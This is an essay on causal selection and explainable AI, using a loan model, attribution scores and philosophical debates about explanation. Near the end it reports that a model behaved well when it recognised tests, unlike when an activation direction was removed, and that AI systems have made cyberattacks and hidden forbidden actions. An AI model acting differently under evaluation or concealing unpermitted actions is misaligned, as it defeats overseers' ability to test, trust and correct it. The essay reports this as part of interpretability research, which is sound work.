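| The event was unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| The event was likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |

When the outcome needed both causes, people gave higher ratings to the one that broke a rule or was unlikely, but when either was enough, they favored the normal one. Blame can't easily explain this reversal, since it should raise a rule-breaker's rating in both cases, but it may still play some part. The preference for the rule-breaker was weaker in the one story with a good outcome, and Icard and colleagues suspect this is because people don't like to credit good results to someone who behaved badly.

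A cause's rating can also depend on how normal the other cause was. Icard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. The coin lands heads and the dice total 12. People gave the coin less credit for the win if Alex had needed more than 11, which is unlikely, than if he had needed more than 2. When Alex could win with either the coin or the dice, this difference disappeared.

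### Measuring causal strength

Icard and colleagues propose a formula that fits all these results. They suppose that people imagine other ways things could have gone, and that they imagine a cause C as present more often the more normal it is. When they imagine C absent, they check whether C was necessary, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. When they imagine C present, they check whether it would have been sufficient even if the background had been somewhat different. The strength of C is then

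P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

Here P stands for normality, which combines how common something is with how well it follows the rules. If only frequency matters, P is an ordinary probability.

Suppose an outcome needs both C and another cause, A, and both occur. C was necessary, so its necessity is 1. Its sufficiency is P(A), because C brings about the outcome only if A is there too. The strength of C is therefore

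1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C).

C's strength falls as C becomes more common and rises as A becomes more common. If instead either cause is enough on its own, C's necessity is 0, because A would have produced the outcome anyway. Its sufficiency is 1, so its strength is P(C).

Without a guarantor, Applicant One needed both income and history. Suppose that 90% of the lender's applicants have sufficient income, that 20% have a clean history, and that the two are independent. Then the scores are

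- income: 1 − 0.9 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.28
- history: 1 − 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.98

People who judged this way would say Applicant One got the loan because of the clean history. Yet the model treats income and history exactly alike, so the difference comes entirely from the other applicants. If 80% of them had clean histories, the score for income would rise to 0.82, even though neither Applicant One nor the model would have changed.

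### Where the formula goes wrong

With only two causes, many theories make the same predictions. Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, used three. In their game, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. Each urn holds 20 balls, of which 1, 10 and 19 are coloured. The player draws a coloured ball from all three, so no single draw was necessary. The strength of each draw is then its probability multiplied by its sufficiency:

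| Coloured balls in the urn | Strength by the formula | Average rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 5.52 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.48 | 6.52 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.50 | 5.12 |

The 191 participants in the main analysis gave the middle urn the highest ratings. The formula ranks the most likely draw slightly ahead, but they gave that draw the lowest average rating.

Quillien and Lucas think people judge a cause by how closely it correlates with the outcome across the alternatives they imagine. In many of the imagined games, the player draws a coloured ball from the urn with 19 coloured balls and a black ball from the urn with 1, so the result depends on the middle urn. They also think people imagine alternatives close to what happened. In their model, each event stays as it was with probability 0.73, and otherwise the model draws it again at random. To test this, they told other participants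 that the player had drawn a black ball from the urn with 19 coloured balls but had won with the other two draws. These participants rated the draw from the urn with 1 coloured ball higher (7.65) than the draw from the middle urn (6.36), as the model predicted.

Across the two experiments, the model's scores correlated at 0.99 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.67 for Icard and colleagues' formula. The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only five averages and the researchers had chosen the value 0.73 partly to fit them. But the reversal between the two experiments is hard to explain if people consider only how likely each draw was.

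Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2026), thinks the older theory can handle the urns in two steps. We first find the likeliest combination of draws that was enough to win, which is the draws from the middle urn and the urn with 19 coloured balls, and then choose the less likely of the two. This gives the right answer, but it is an extra rule that doesn't follow from the formula, which gives the likeliest draw the highest score.

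The choice of rule can change which cause we cite, as it does for Applicant Two, who had all three features. If the percentages for income and history stay the same and 10% of applicants have a guarantor, the formula gives income 0.25, history 0.18 and the guarantor 0.10, so we would cite the income. We would cite the history if we followed Woodward's two steps. Quillien and Lucas's correlations are 0.44 for the guarantor, 0.42 for history and 0.13 for income, so we would cite the guarantor. For Applicant One, we would cite the history as the main cause of approval under all three rules, so a designer who tested them only on simple cases might not notice that they differ.

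The formula also fails in a case that bears on refusals, which people probably ask about more often than approvals. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard that Woodward describes, participants watched animations in which a ball went through a gate only if two other balls both got past their blockers. When both got through, people cited the one that was usually blocked, as expected. When both were blocked, either blockage was enough to keep the ball from going through the gate, so the formula favours the more usual one. But people chose each half the time. If the same holds for loans, someone refused for lacking both income and a clean history might find both reasons equally natural, however common each problem is.

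Sometimes normality makes no difference. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. People say that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, whether or not she often throws rocks. Woodward reports unpublished experiments with simulated collisions in which the object that arrived first got the highest possible rating and the one it pre-empted got zero, no matter how common each event was. He concludes that these judgments don't involve selection, because Billy's rock is not a candidate. Likewise, the guarantor is not a candidate in a program that stops as soon as it has found the income and the history. We need to know which factors were causes before we can ask which of them people would select.

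### What is selection for?

A formula can match people's judgments without showing that they have any reason to judge that way. Woodward compares four possible reasons.

We care whether an outcome would have happened without a cause (necessity) and whether the cause would bring it about again (sufficiency). It seems sensible to combine the two, but there are several ways to do so. Judea Pearl had already defined a probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, which gives necessity more weight when cause and effect are both common. Icard and colleagues instead give necessity more weight when the cause is rare. Their version fits the experiments better, but Woodward wants to know why this weighting is reasonable.

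One explanation is that people single out the cause where it would be best to intervene. If a fire needs both dry leaves and a lit match, and the leaves are usually there but a match seldom is, we should bring a match to start one, so it makes sense to single out the match. When either of two diseases is enough to kill, preventing the common one saves more people, so it makes sense to single out that one. In the pen story, we would do best to get the professor to follow the rule. This seems to me the natural way to choose which causes to cite for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

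How common a cause is doesn't determine where to intervene, though. Lightning is rare, but nobody can do much about it. An applicant may find it easier to add a guarantor than to repair a credit history, regardless of how many other applicants have a guarantor or a good credit history.

A doctor who sees symptoms that either of two diseases would produce should suspect the more common one. Woodward, who credits the idea to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, suggests that people may reason the same way whenever either of two causes would be enough, even if they know that both were present. When an outcome needs both causes, they may instead ask what would most likely have prevented it. When there is no fire, the reason is usually that there was no match, so they cite the match when there is one. Guessing from frequencies is sensible for a doctor with little information, but it is less useful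 for explaining a model's output, because anyone with access to the model can check which features the input had.

Some causes are robustly sufficient, meaning that they produce their effect under many different conditions. Malnutrition doesn't kill by itself, but it does in combination with any of many infections. If one infection had not killed a malnourished patient, another might have. Since each infection is rarer than malnutrition, the formula of Icard and colleagues gives more weight to the infection, and doctors usually put the infection on the death certificate. But treating the malnutrition would be a better way to prevent such deaths. Woodward knows of no experiments on what people say about such cases, but he thinks there is a good argument for citing the malnutrition even if most people wouldn't. A theory of what selection is for can therefore be a reason to change how we select.

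### Selection in science

Scientists also leave most causes in the background. Franklin-Hall thinks they look for explanations that make the event as stable as possible while ruling out as few possibilities as possible. Adding detail rules out more possibilities. To measure the stability an explanation adds, we imagine many small changes to the world before the event, and count how many more of the resulting worlds contain the event once we make sure the cited cause is present. In an ordinary forest, nearly all of these worlds contain oxygen anyway, so adding it makes a fire hardly any more stable, whereas adding the cigarette makes a large difference. In a factory that pumps out its oxygen, a leak of oxygen would also make a large difference, so we would cite it.

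We can try this on the loan model by using the lender's other applicants as the imagined worlds. Without guarantors, applicants need both sufficient income and a clean history, and 18% have both. If everyone had a clean history, 90% would qualify, a gain of 72 percentage points. If everyone had sufficient income, only 20% would, a gain of 2 points. So the history is the better cause to cite on this account too. But when either of two causes is enough, ensuring one adds as much stability as ensuring the other, because each guarantees the outcome. Franklin-Hall's account therefore gives no reason, apart from cost, for the preference for normal causes that Icard and colleagues found.

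Franklin-Hall's account explains why biologists select different causes in different species. They say chromosomes determine a mammal's sex but temperature determines a turtle's, although both animals need suitable genes and a suitable environment. The chromosome a mammal inherits from its father could easily have been different, and so could the temperature of a turtle's egg. Franklin-Hall objects that rival accounts, on which a cause stands out relative to some framework or population, still have to explain why people choose that framework or population.

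She criticizes, among others, C. Kenneth Waters, who argued in 2007 that biologists select the causes that *actually* vary in the population they are studying. An enzyme called RNA polymerase is necessary for copying DNA into RNA, but it is much the same throughout a typical cell, while the DNA sequence varies. DNA is also highly *specific*: many small changes in its sequence produce many corresponding small changes in the RNA. Waters's account would explain why we usually cite a neural network's input and not its weights, since only the input varies across the runs of one trained model. If we gave the same application to two different models, we would have to cite the weights.

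*Causal selection in context* (Farrell 2023) shows that specificity doesn't fully explain which causes biologists single out. People call phenylketonuria a genetic disease, even though diet is a more specific cause of how severe the symptoms are than the mutation is. Patients can't break down a substance called phenylalanine, and their symptoms get steadily worse the more of it they eat. Doctors treat the condition with a restricted diet.

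Ross (2018), in *Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept*, explains causal selection in terms of control. Scientists choose what to explain, find the factors that give some control over it, and then select those that give the kind of control they want. They often select several causes at once, such as the whole sequence of substances through which a cell turns glucose into pyruvate. The kind of control sought depends on what people want, but whether a factor provides it is a fact about the factor.

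Farrell objects that the kinds of causes scientists' methods can find help determine which goals they adopt, so scientists don't set their goals first and look for causes afterwards. The same could easily happen in interpretability research. A laboratory with good tools for patching attention heads has a reason to ask questions it can answer with those tools.

### Does selection make causation depend on us?

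Bebb and Beebee worry about what this implies for causation itself. In their example, Jack promised to water a neighbour's plant but forgot, and the plant died. It would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it, but people say that only Jack's failure caused its death. If people are right, what causes what depends partly on who made a promise, so causation is not independent of human interests.

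The two main ways to resist this conclusion are to say that people's judgments are mistaken, perhaps because blame distorts them, or that the Queen's failure was also a cause but would be odd to mention in conversation. Bebb and Beebee think the existing experiments can't settle the matter, partly because researchers' questions are poorly suited to separating what people believe from what they find worth saying.

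Woodward replies that we don't need to find one concept of causation behind every causal judgment. How often people swallow a poison doesn't affect how likely it is to kill someone who does, or whether it killed a particular person. We are answering a different question when we single out a cause, so normality can affect which cause we select without affecting those other judgments. The loan model supports this reply. We used its truth table to work out which features were causally relevant before we knew how common any of them were, and the percentages changed only which feature we would mention.

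### Building selection into explanations of AI

Tim Miller, who worked on the StarCraft II explanations, argued in a 2019 survey of philosophy and psychology that researchers in explainable AI should learn from how people explain things to one another. People expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and which ones they select depends partly on what is abnormal. A program that selected causes this way would give shorter and more natural explanations.

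It could also leave out what the user most needs to know. Applicant One would hear, correctly, that the loan was due to a clean credit history. Income scored low as a cause only because most applicants have enough of it, but an applicant who is about to lose a job needs to know that the loan also depended on income.

The omission can be worse when either of two causes is enough for a refusal. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who lacks a clean credit history and anyone from a particular district. 80% of applicants lack a clean history, and 5% live in the district. For an applicant refused on both grounds, the formula of Icard and colleagues gives the credit history a strength of 0.8 and the district 0.05. A program that reported only the stronger cause would cite the history, and the applicant might spend years repairing it and then be refused again because of the district. If clean histories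 are as common in the district as elsewhere, an auditor reading these explanations would see the district cited for only one in five of the applicants refused from there.

Telling the program that lenders shouldn't use the district would not help. In the experiments, when either cause was enough, people gave a lower rating to the one that broke a rule. A program that copied them would be least likely to mention a forbidden reason when the lender also had a permitted one. It would be safer to find all the sufficient explanations and then use normality only to decide which to show first.

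## Which kind of explanation serves which purpose?

An applicant whom a lender has turned down usually wants the decision changed, while an auditor wants to know whether the lender's model uses information it shouldn't. They need to know different things about the same model, and so do people with other aims:

| Purpose | What the explanation must contain | What supplies it best |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting or changing a decision | The data used, and the smallest changes that would reverse the decision | Contrastive explanations |
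| Predicting new outputs | A rule, and the range of inputs it covers | A full list of sufficient explanations |
| Finding a fault | The step at which the computation goes wrong | Circuits, with interventions to test them |
| Auditing for a forbidden feature | Whether changing the feature ever changes an output | Many runs of the model with the feature changed |
| Understanding the mechanism | The parts that matter and how they combine | Circuits, with tests against rival accounts |

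### Contesting or changing a decision

Suppose the loan model declines Applicant Three, who lacks a sufficient income, a clean history and a guarantor. There are two contrastive explanations. Applicant Three could get the loan by finding a guarantor, or by getting both a sufficient income and a clean history.

If we calculate Shapley scores as we did for the other applicants, the missing guarantor gets −11/24, and income and history get −2/24 each. The guarantor rightly ranks first, since adding one is the only single change that would work. A better income would do nothing unless the history improved too, but an applicant could take income's score to mean that raising it would help a little, spend a year doing so, and be refused again.

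An applicant contesting a decision needs to know more than how to reverse it, because they may want to argue that the lender's data were wrong or that the lender had no right to use them. Suppose the lender had recorded a bad credit history by mistake. Applicant Three could get the record corrected and still be refused the loan, but the correction would reverse the refusal of someone with a sufficient income and no guarantor. Both applicants need to know that the model used their credit history and what else the decision depended on.

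People can usually choose what they want an explanation for, but European data protection law sets the purpose when they ask about an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that the main purpose of the right to "meaningful information" is to let people express their point of view on the decision and contest it. The Court began by interpreting the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law use words for "useful", the Romanian version has "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

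It concluded that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex the system, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The company would also have to explain the mismatch in this case between the score it had sent the customer, which showed very good credit standing, and its actual profiling, which did not.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, which is close to asking for a contrastive explanation. It didn't say how many such changes a company has to mention. One seems too few, because if the lender told Applicant Three only about the guarantor, an applicant who knew nobody willing to be one would see no way forward.

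A short explanation is also hard to check. The expert in the Austrian case wanted the company to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own, so that the customer could verify what the company told her. The CJEU did not require this, and it treated the right to check one's personal data as separate from the right to an explanation. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore read the formula even when the customer receives only a few sentences. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

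### Scores and the effects of a change

The problem with Applicant Three's scores is a general one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some of the most popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their result covers every linear method that is also complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear and complete.

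We can see why from four models that each turn an applicant's income into a rating between 0 and 1. The applicant earns €50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero.

| Model | Rating at €0 | at €40,000 | at €50,000 | at €60,000 | Attribution score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

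Income is the only feature, so completeness alone requires its score to equal the rating at €50,000 minus the rating at €0. Models A, B and C all give income a score of 0.5, but a €10,000 raise would improve the applicant's rating in A, lower it in B and not change it in C. Model D treats incomes near €50,000 exactly as A does, but gives income a score with the opposite sign. The score depends on the model's rating at the baseline, while the applicant is asking about incomes close to their own.

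Suppose a test uses only the score to predict whether a raise would help. Its chance of returning "yes" is the same for A and B. If that chance is q, the test is right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, as they would if we guessed without the score. The theorem extends this to any test that uses complete and linear scores. In the worst case, the test's sensitivity (its chance of detecting an effect that is there) and its specificity (its chance of correctly reporting that the effect is absent) can't add up to more than 1.

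The proof needs two assumptions. The models must be flexible enough that we could change a model's behavior far from an input without changing it nearby, and the baseline must lie at least partly in the region we could change. Neural networks easily meet the first assumption. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. For them, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly. Having more features doesn't avoid the problem, because we can build a model by adding up one function for each feature, and SHAP and integrated gradients will then score each feature as if its function were the whole model.

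Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features it shouldn't rely on, and telling people what to change. These are worst-case results, so scores may still be informative about a particular trained network. But a user who has only the scores can't tell whether they are informative about that network.

A simple way to avoid the problem is to decide exactly what we want to know and then run the model. To find out whether earning €60,000 would help, we enter €60,000. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated runs like this can do better than many attribution methods that are more complex. We could also make €60,000 the baseline. Income's score would then be −0.1 in A, 0.1 in B and 0 in C, which distinguishes the three models, but calculating it takes the same two runs. A program that searches for contrastive explanations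 is useful when there are many features, because there are far more combinations of changes to try.

### Predicting new outputs

We can also use each sufficient explanation to make predictions. From Applicant One's explanation, we can predict that the model will approve anyone with a high enough income and a clean history, which gives us the output for two of the eight possible forms. If we add that a guarantor is also enough, and that nothing else is, we can predict the output for all eight.

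Attribution scores don't support such predictions. Without the income, the model's output for Applicant One would change from 1 to 0. Subtracting income's score of 7/24 from 1 gives 17/24, which is not a possible output.

A prediction based on a sufficient explanation is reliable only for the inputs that the explanation covers. For example, one set of pixels on a blank background was enough for a network to classify the image as a ladybug, but it was no longer enough once a few more pixels of the photograph were added.

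A correct rule doesn't help people who can't apply it, so we need experiments. Madumal and colleagues ran one with 120 people, recruited online and split equally into four groups. Everyone watched short clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group got no explanations. Another was told which variable an action was likely to increase. A third could ask why the agent did or didn't do something, and received the shortened causal chains described earlier. The last group received a more detailed version of these chains, which broke actions into smaller ones.

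Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They got two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanations | Average score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal chains | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
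| None | 8.53 |

The group with causal chains did significantly better than the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). The group with detailed chains did not do significantly better than either. The difference between the two causal groups could easily be chance (p = 0.735), so the results don't show that detail was harmful. The groups did slightly worse at predicting behaviour that they could work out only by combining several earlier explanations.

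Participants' opinions of the explanations didn't reliably reflect this benefit. They rated the causal chains as more complete, more sufficient and more satisfying than the explanations that cited relevant variables. But they didn't rate the chains significantly higher for helping them understand, even though their prediction scores suggest that the chains did help. The explanations also didn't significantly increase trust in the agent. Madumal and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

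No group saw attribution scores, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether causal chains are better than SHAP for this purpose. The experiment also doesn't show that the explanations, which relied on the hand-drawn graph, described what the network was computing. They don't need to describe it to be useful for prediction, as long as the agent behaves as the graph implies.

Circuits can support predictions too. Wang and colleagues used theirs to predict when GPT-2 small would give the wrong name. But explanations of a network's internals often hold for the researchers' own prompts and fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues cite several cases from others' work, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and a circuit that proved brittle when the type of data changed.

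### Finding a fault

To repair a model, an engineer needs to know where the computation goes wrong, and can seldom learn this from input features. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied 129 two-choice questions, all of which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the rate expected from guessing.

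Either a minimal set of causes or a set of attribution scores could identify the added sentence. But the researchers had added it themselves and wanted to know what it did inside the network. It might have led the model to represent the wrong answer as correct, or something might have kept the model from giving the right one.

The researchers' explanation involves attention. How much an attention head reads from an earlier token depends on a comparison between a "query" from the current position and a "key" from the earlier one. Readable units that detect harm contributed to the keys, units associated with refusal contributed to the queries, and together they reduced certain heads' attention to the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed a single refusal unit, accuracy rose to 93%.

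That result is useful because it gives an engineer something specific to change. The attention pattern supports the diagnosis, but the result doesn't prove all of it, because the intervention could have worked through a dormant pathway. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

A repair can also have side effects that the explanation of one error doesn't cover. A unit associated with refusal presumably helps the model turn down dangerous requests, so an engineer who switched it off to improve quiz answers might also make the model refuse fewer of those requests. To repair a model safely, we need to know what else a component does, and a minimal circuit for one behaviour omits that by design.

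### Auditing for a forbidden feature

Explanations of single decisions are a bad way to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. The second lender refuses anyone without a clean credit history and anyone from a particular district. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 800 lack a clean history, 50 live in the district, and 40 are in both groups.

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* argues that people who receive an adverse decision need two kinds of counterfactual. One identifies changes under their control that would have led to a better result. The other shows that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as their sex, would not have done so. The paper holds that these are enough for a good explanation and that feature scores, such as those from LIME and SHAP, are not essential.

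But the lender could truthfully tell all 40 people that they would have been refused even if they had lived elsewhere. These counterfactuals would seem to be evidence of fairness, even though the lender rejects people for their address. A full list of sufficient explanations would reveal this, since it would include the district on its own. Changing the district on every application and running the model again would also reveal it, because the decision would change for all 200 applicants with a clean history. The 10 who live in the district would get loans, and the other 190 would lose theirs. An auditor who tested only the refusals would see a change in just 10 of 810 cases.

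Attribution scores are less reliable here because even a feature that determines the output can have a Shapley score of zero. The impossibility theorems also apply to this task, so a low score on a sample of applications doesn't clear the lender.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that counterfactual explanations, like attribution scores, can cite suppressor variables. Citing them is right for an audit of what the model uses, but the auditor can't conclude from such an explanation that people with different values of a cited feature differ in creditworthiness.

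Often the forbidden feature isn't an input. A lender may never ask about ethnicity but use postcodes that correlate with it, so the form has no ethnicity field for an auditor to change. The auditor can compare how often different groups get loans, or look inside the network for signs that it has inferred an applicant's ethnicity from other data. Joshi and colleagues warn against stopping there, because a network may not use an attribute that a researcher can read off its activations. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to intervene on the activations.

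*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes such an intervention. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. But the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

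In this case, whether the model was taking a test should have made no difference. Editing the input could not easily remove that feature, because the model would still be taking a test. The 8% is still only a rough guide to how the model would behave outside tests, because the intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and a direction in activation space may carry other information too.

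### Understanding the mechanism

People who want to understand how a network works, without a repair or an audit in mind, need circuits. Because a network usually has several circuits that pass the standard tests, people also need a way to choose among them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a framework for choosing between explanations. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces a continuous causal chain, and makes predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that meet these conditions, they favor those with *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish these from explanatory *values*, the properties that researchers happen to prize.

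They collect the virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give mathematical definitions for most of them. Let E be an explanation and x₁, …, xₙ the data it is meant to explain.

- **Accuracy** is P(x₁, …, xₙ | E), the probability of the data if E is true.
- **Co-explanation** is log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − Σ log P(xᵢ | E). It measures how much better E accounts for the data together than one at a time.
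- **Fruitfulness** is the probability that E gives to new data, which nobody had when they came up with it.
- **Simplicity** can mean citing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
- An explanation is **hard to vary** if no small change to it would increase log(accuracy) minus complexity.

To illustrate co-explanation, suppose an unfamiliar model approves ten applications in a row. One hypothesis is that it either approves everyone or declines everyone, with equal probability. Each approval then has a probability of 1/2, and so do all ten together, so the co-explanation is −1 − (−10) = 9 bits. Another hypothesis is that the model tosses a fair coin for each applicant. Each approval still has a probability of 1/2, but the co-explanation is 0.

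The rule for the loan model is hard to vary. Adding a clause about postcodes that never changes a decision would make the rule longer but no more accurate, and deleting the clause about guarantors would make it wrongly predict refusals for three of the eight forms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary are the virtues that matter most when choosing between explanations. They think the field neglects simplicity and co-explanation, and seldom looks for general laws of neural networks. They find *compact proofs* the most promising method, in which researchers use their understanding of a network to write a short formal proof about its performance.

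The definitions clarify disagreements but don't settle all of them. Explanations can rank differently on each of the three kinds of simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't give a formula for weighing one virtue against another.

### The turn to practical aims

The largest laboratories have become less willing to pursue understanding for its own sake. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. For each project, the team looks for a *proxy task*, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress toward the larger goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new methods only if those fail.

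This change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which the team spent much of 2024. Researchers had judged these tools by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations with few active units. The team improved its results on this measure but couldn't say what a smaller error meant for anyone trying to understand a model. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, they showed that the team had been mostly wrong to predict that a classifier using a few readable units would perform better on unfamiliar data.

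Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction and now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less about why they acted. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led to the decision. These are questions about the causes of particular outputs, so the focus on practical research has made it more urgent to know which causes to cite.

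Some researchers regret the change. One reader of the DeepMind statement objected that the greatest discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team leaves room for curiosity but recommends a time limit and checking the results on a proxy task.

Joshi and colleagues object for a different reason: usefulness can't replace accuracy. Success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would do just as well on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They think the classifiers that performed poorly on unfamiliar data illustrate this, because the training data had not determined which readable units would carry over.

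One reply draws on Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who count practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness. An explanation that helps with tasks it wasn't designed for has passed a new test, which is a sign that it is true. DeepMind's team could add that practical tests exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders when older measures of accuracy had not.

I think the reply is right about tests that a false explanation would probably fail, but a false explanation can pass many practical tests. Suppose our original lender told everyone it turned down that its model approves only people with guarantors. This is false, but the model never declines anyone who has a guarantor, so the explanation would work for every applicant who finds one. It would also keep an applicant with a wrongly recorded credit history from discovering the error. The advice would be useful, but the CJEU requires the lender to describe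 the procedure it "actually applied", and this explanation would not do that.

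## Is causal relevance fixed by the world or by the explainer's interests?

A lender who says its model approves only people with guarantors is wrong, and neither the usefulness of the advice nor anyone's interests can make that explanation true. But people can also disagree about an explanation when neither has said anything false. Suppose one loan officer says the model approved Applicant One because of sufficient income and a clean history. A colleague adds that the lack of a guarantor mattered too, because with a guarantor the applicant could have lost the income and still got the loan. Both accept the same truth table, so if only one of them has given the right explanation, something other than the truth table must make it right.

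### Relevance as something to discover

Realists about relevance think that the world determines which causes are relevant. Wesley Salmon held that we explain an event by showing how it fits into the world's causal network, which exists whether or not anyone asks about it. Michael Strevens compares philosophers who study how scientists communicate explanations to astronomers who study how the atmosphere distorts starlight so that they can see past the distortion. His procedure of deleting and weakening statements is supposed to find the difference-makers themselves.

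The best argument for realism is that people can be wrong about what explains what. Aristotelians explained a stone's fall by the goal it was moving towards, and we now say they were mistaken, not that they merely had other interests. Likewise, a loan officer who has seen a model approve many applicants from good districts may be sure that postcodes explain the approvals, but the officer is wrong because the model doesn't use postcodes.

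But realists also disagree with one another in ways that no experiment seems able to settle. A rock dropped from a height of one metre hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. Carl Hempel held that an explanation of that speed has to include a law of nature. Bradford Skow, a realist who thinks only causes and grounds can be reasons why an event happened, leaves the law out. He thinks the law explains why the drop is a reason for the speed, but isn't itself a reason for the speed.

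We could have the same dispute about whether the loan rule "approve = (I and H) or G" is part of the explanation of Applicant One's approval or only explains why income and history count as reasons. Either way, the applicant could make the same plans and an engineer would run the same tests. This suggests that some disputes about relevance concern how to organise an explanation, not what happened. It doesn't refute realism, since a fact about relevance can exist without being useful.

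### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen challenges realism more directly with a story in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980). A guest is having tea with an old French aristocrat, the Chevalier, on his terrace when the shadow of a tower moves towards them. The guest asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier says that he built it in 1930, on the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because the queen would have been 175 years old that year. Given the tower's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, the shadow has to be as long as it is.

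That night a maid tells the guest another story. The tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high.

We normally think a tower's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, even though we can calculate either from the other. In a story by van Fraassen, a maid's account of a tower makes the length of the shadow seem to explain the tower's height. Van Fraassen concludes that the direction of an explanation depends on the context in which someone asks for it.

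A realist can answer that the shadow explains nothing in the maid's story. The Chevalier's *wish* for a long shadow came before the tower and caused him to build it that high. Similarly, a neural network's weights explain its outputs, but engineers adjusted the weights to get certain outputs, so what they wanted helps to explain the weights. Neither example reverses the direction of causation.

Van Fraassen's theory doesn't depend on the story, however. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question has three parts:

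- the *topic*, which is the fact that we want to explain;
- the *contrast class*, which contains the topic and its alternatives;
- the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

If someone asks why blood circulates through the body, we could answer that the heart pumps it or that it carries oxygen to the tissues. These answers give different sorts of reason. Similarly, someone who asks why a conductor in a power station is warped may want to know what events led to the warping, what standing conditions made it possible, or what function it serves.

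For van Fraassen, "because" signals only that what follows is a reason of the requested kind. He compares being an explanation to being a daughter. Every daughter is a woman, but she is a daughter only in relation to someone else. Likewise, every explanation consists of ordinary descriptive information, which becomes an explanation only in relation to a question. On this view our two loan officers needn't disagree, because one has listed what secured the approval and the other has described what it depended on.

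### Can anything explain anything?

In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, which first appeared in 1987, Kitcher and Salmon (1997) object that this theory allows far too much. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A why-question consists of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation R.
2. A true statement A is relevant to the question exactly when A bears R to the topic and the contrast class.
3. Van Fraassen's formal definition doesn't restrict R, so any way of pairing statements will do.
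4. Take any two true statements, A and P. We can define an R that A bears to P and its contrast class, and that no other statement bears to them.
5. In a context that supplies this R, A is the only explanation of P. Almost anything can therefore explain almost anything.
6. To avoid this result, we have to restrict R to relations of genuine relevance.
7. But then a theory that captures those relations has an objective merit beyond fitting what we can observe. Van Fraassen denies that theories have any such merit.

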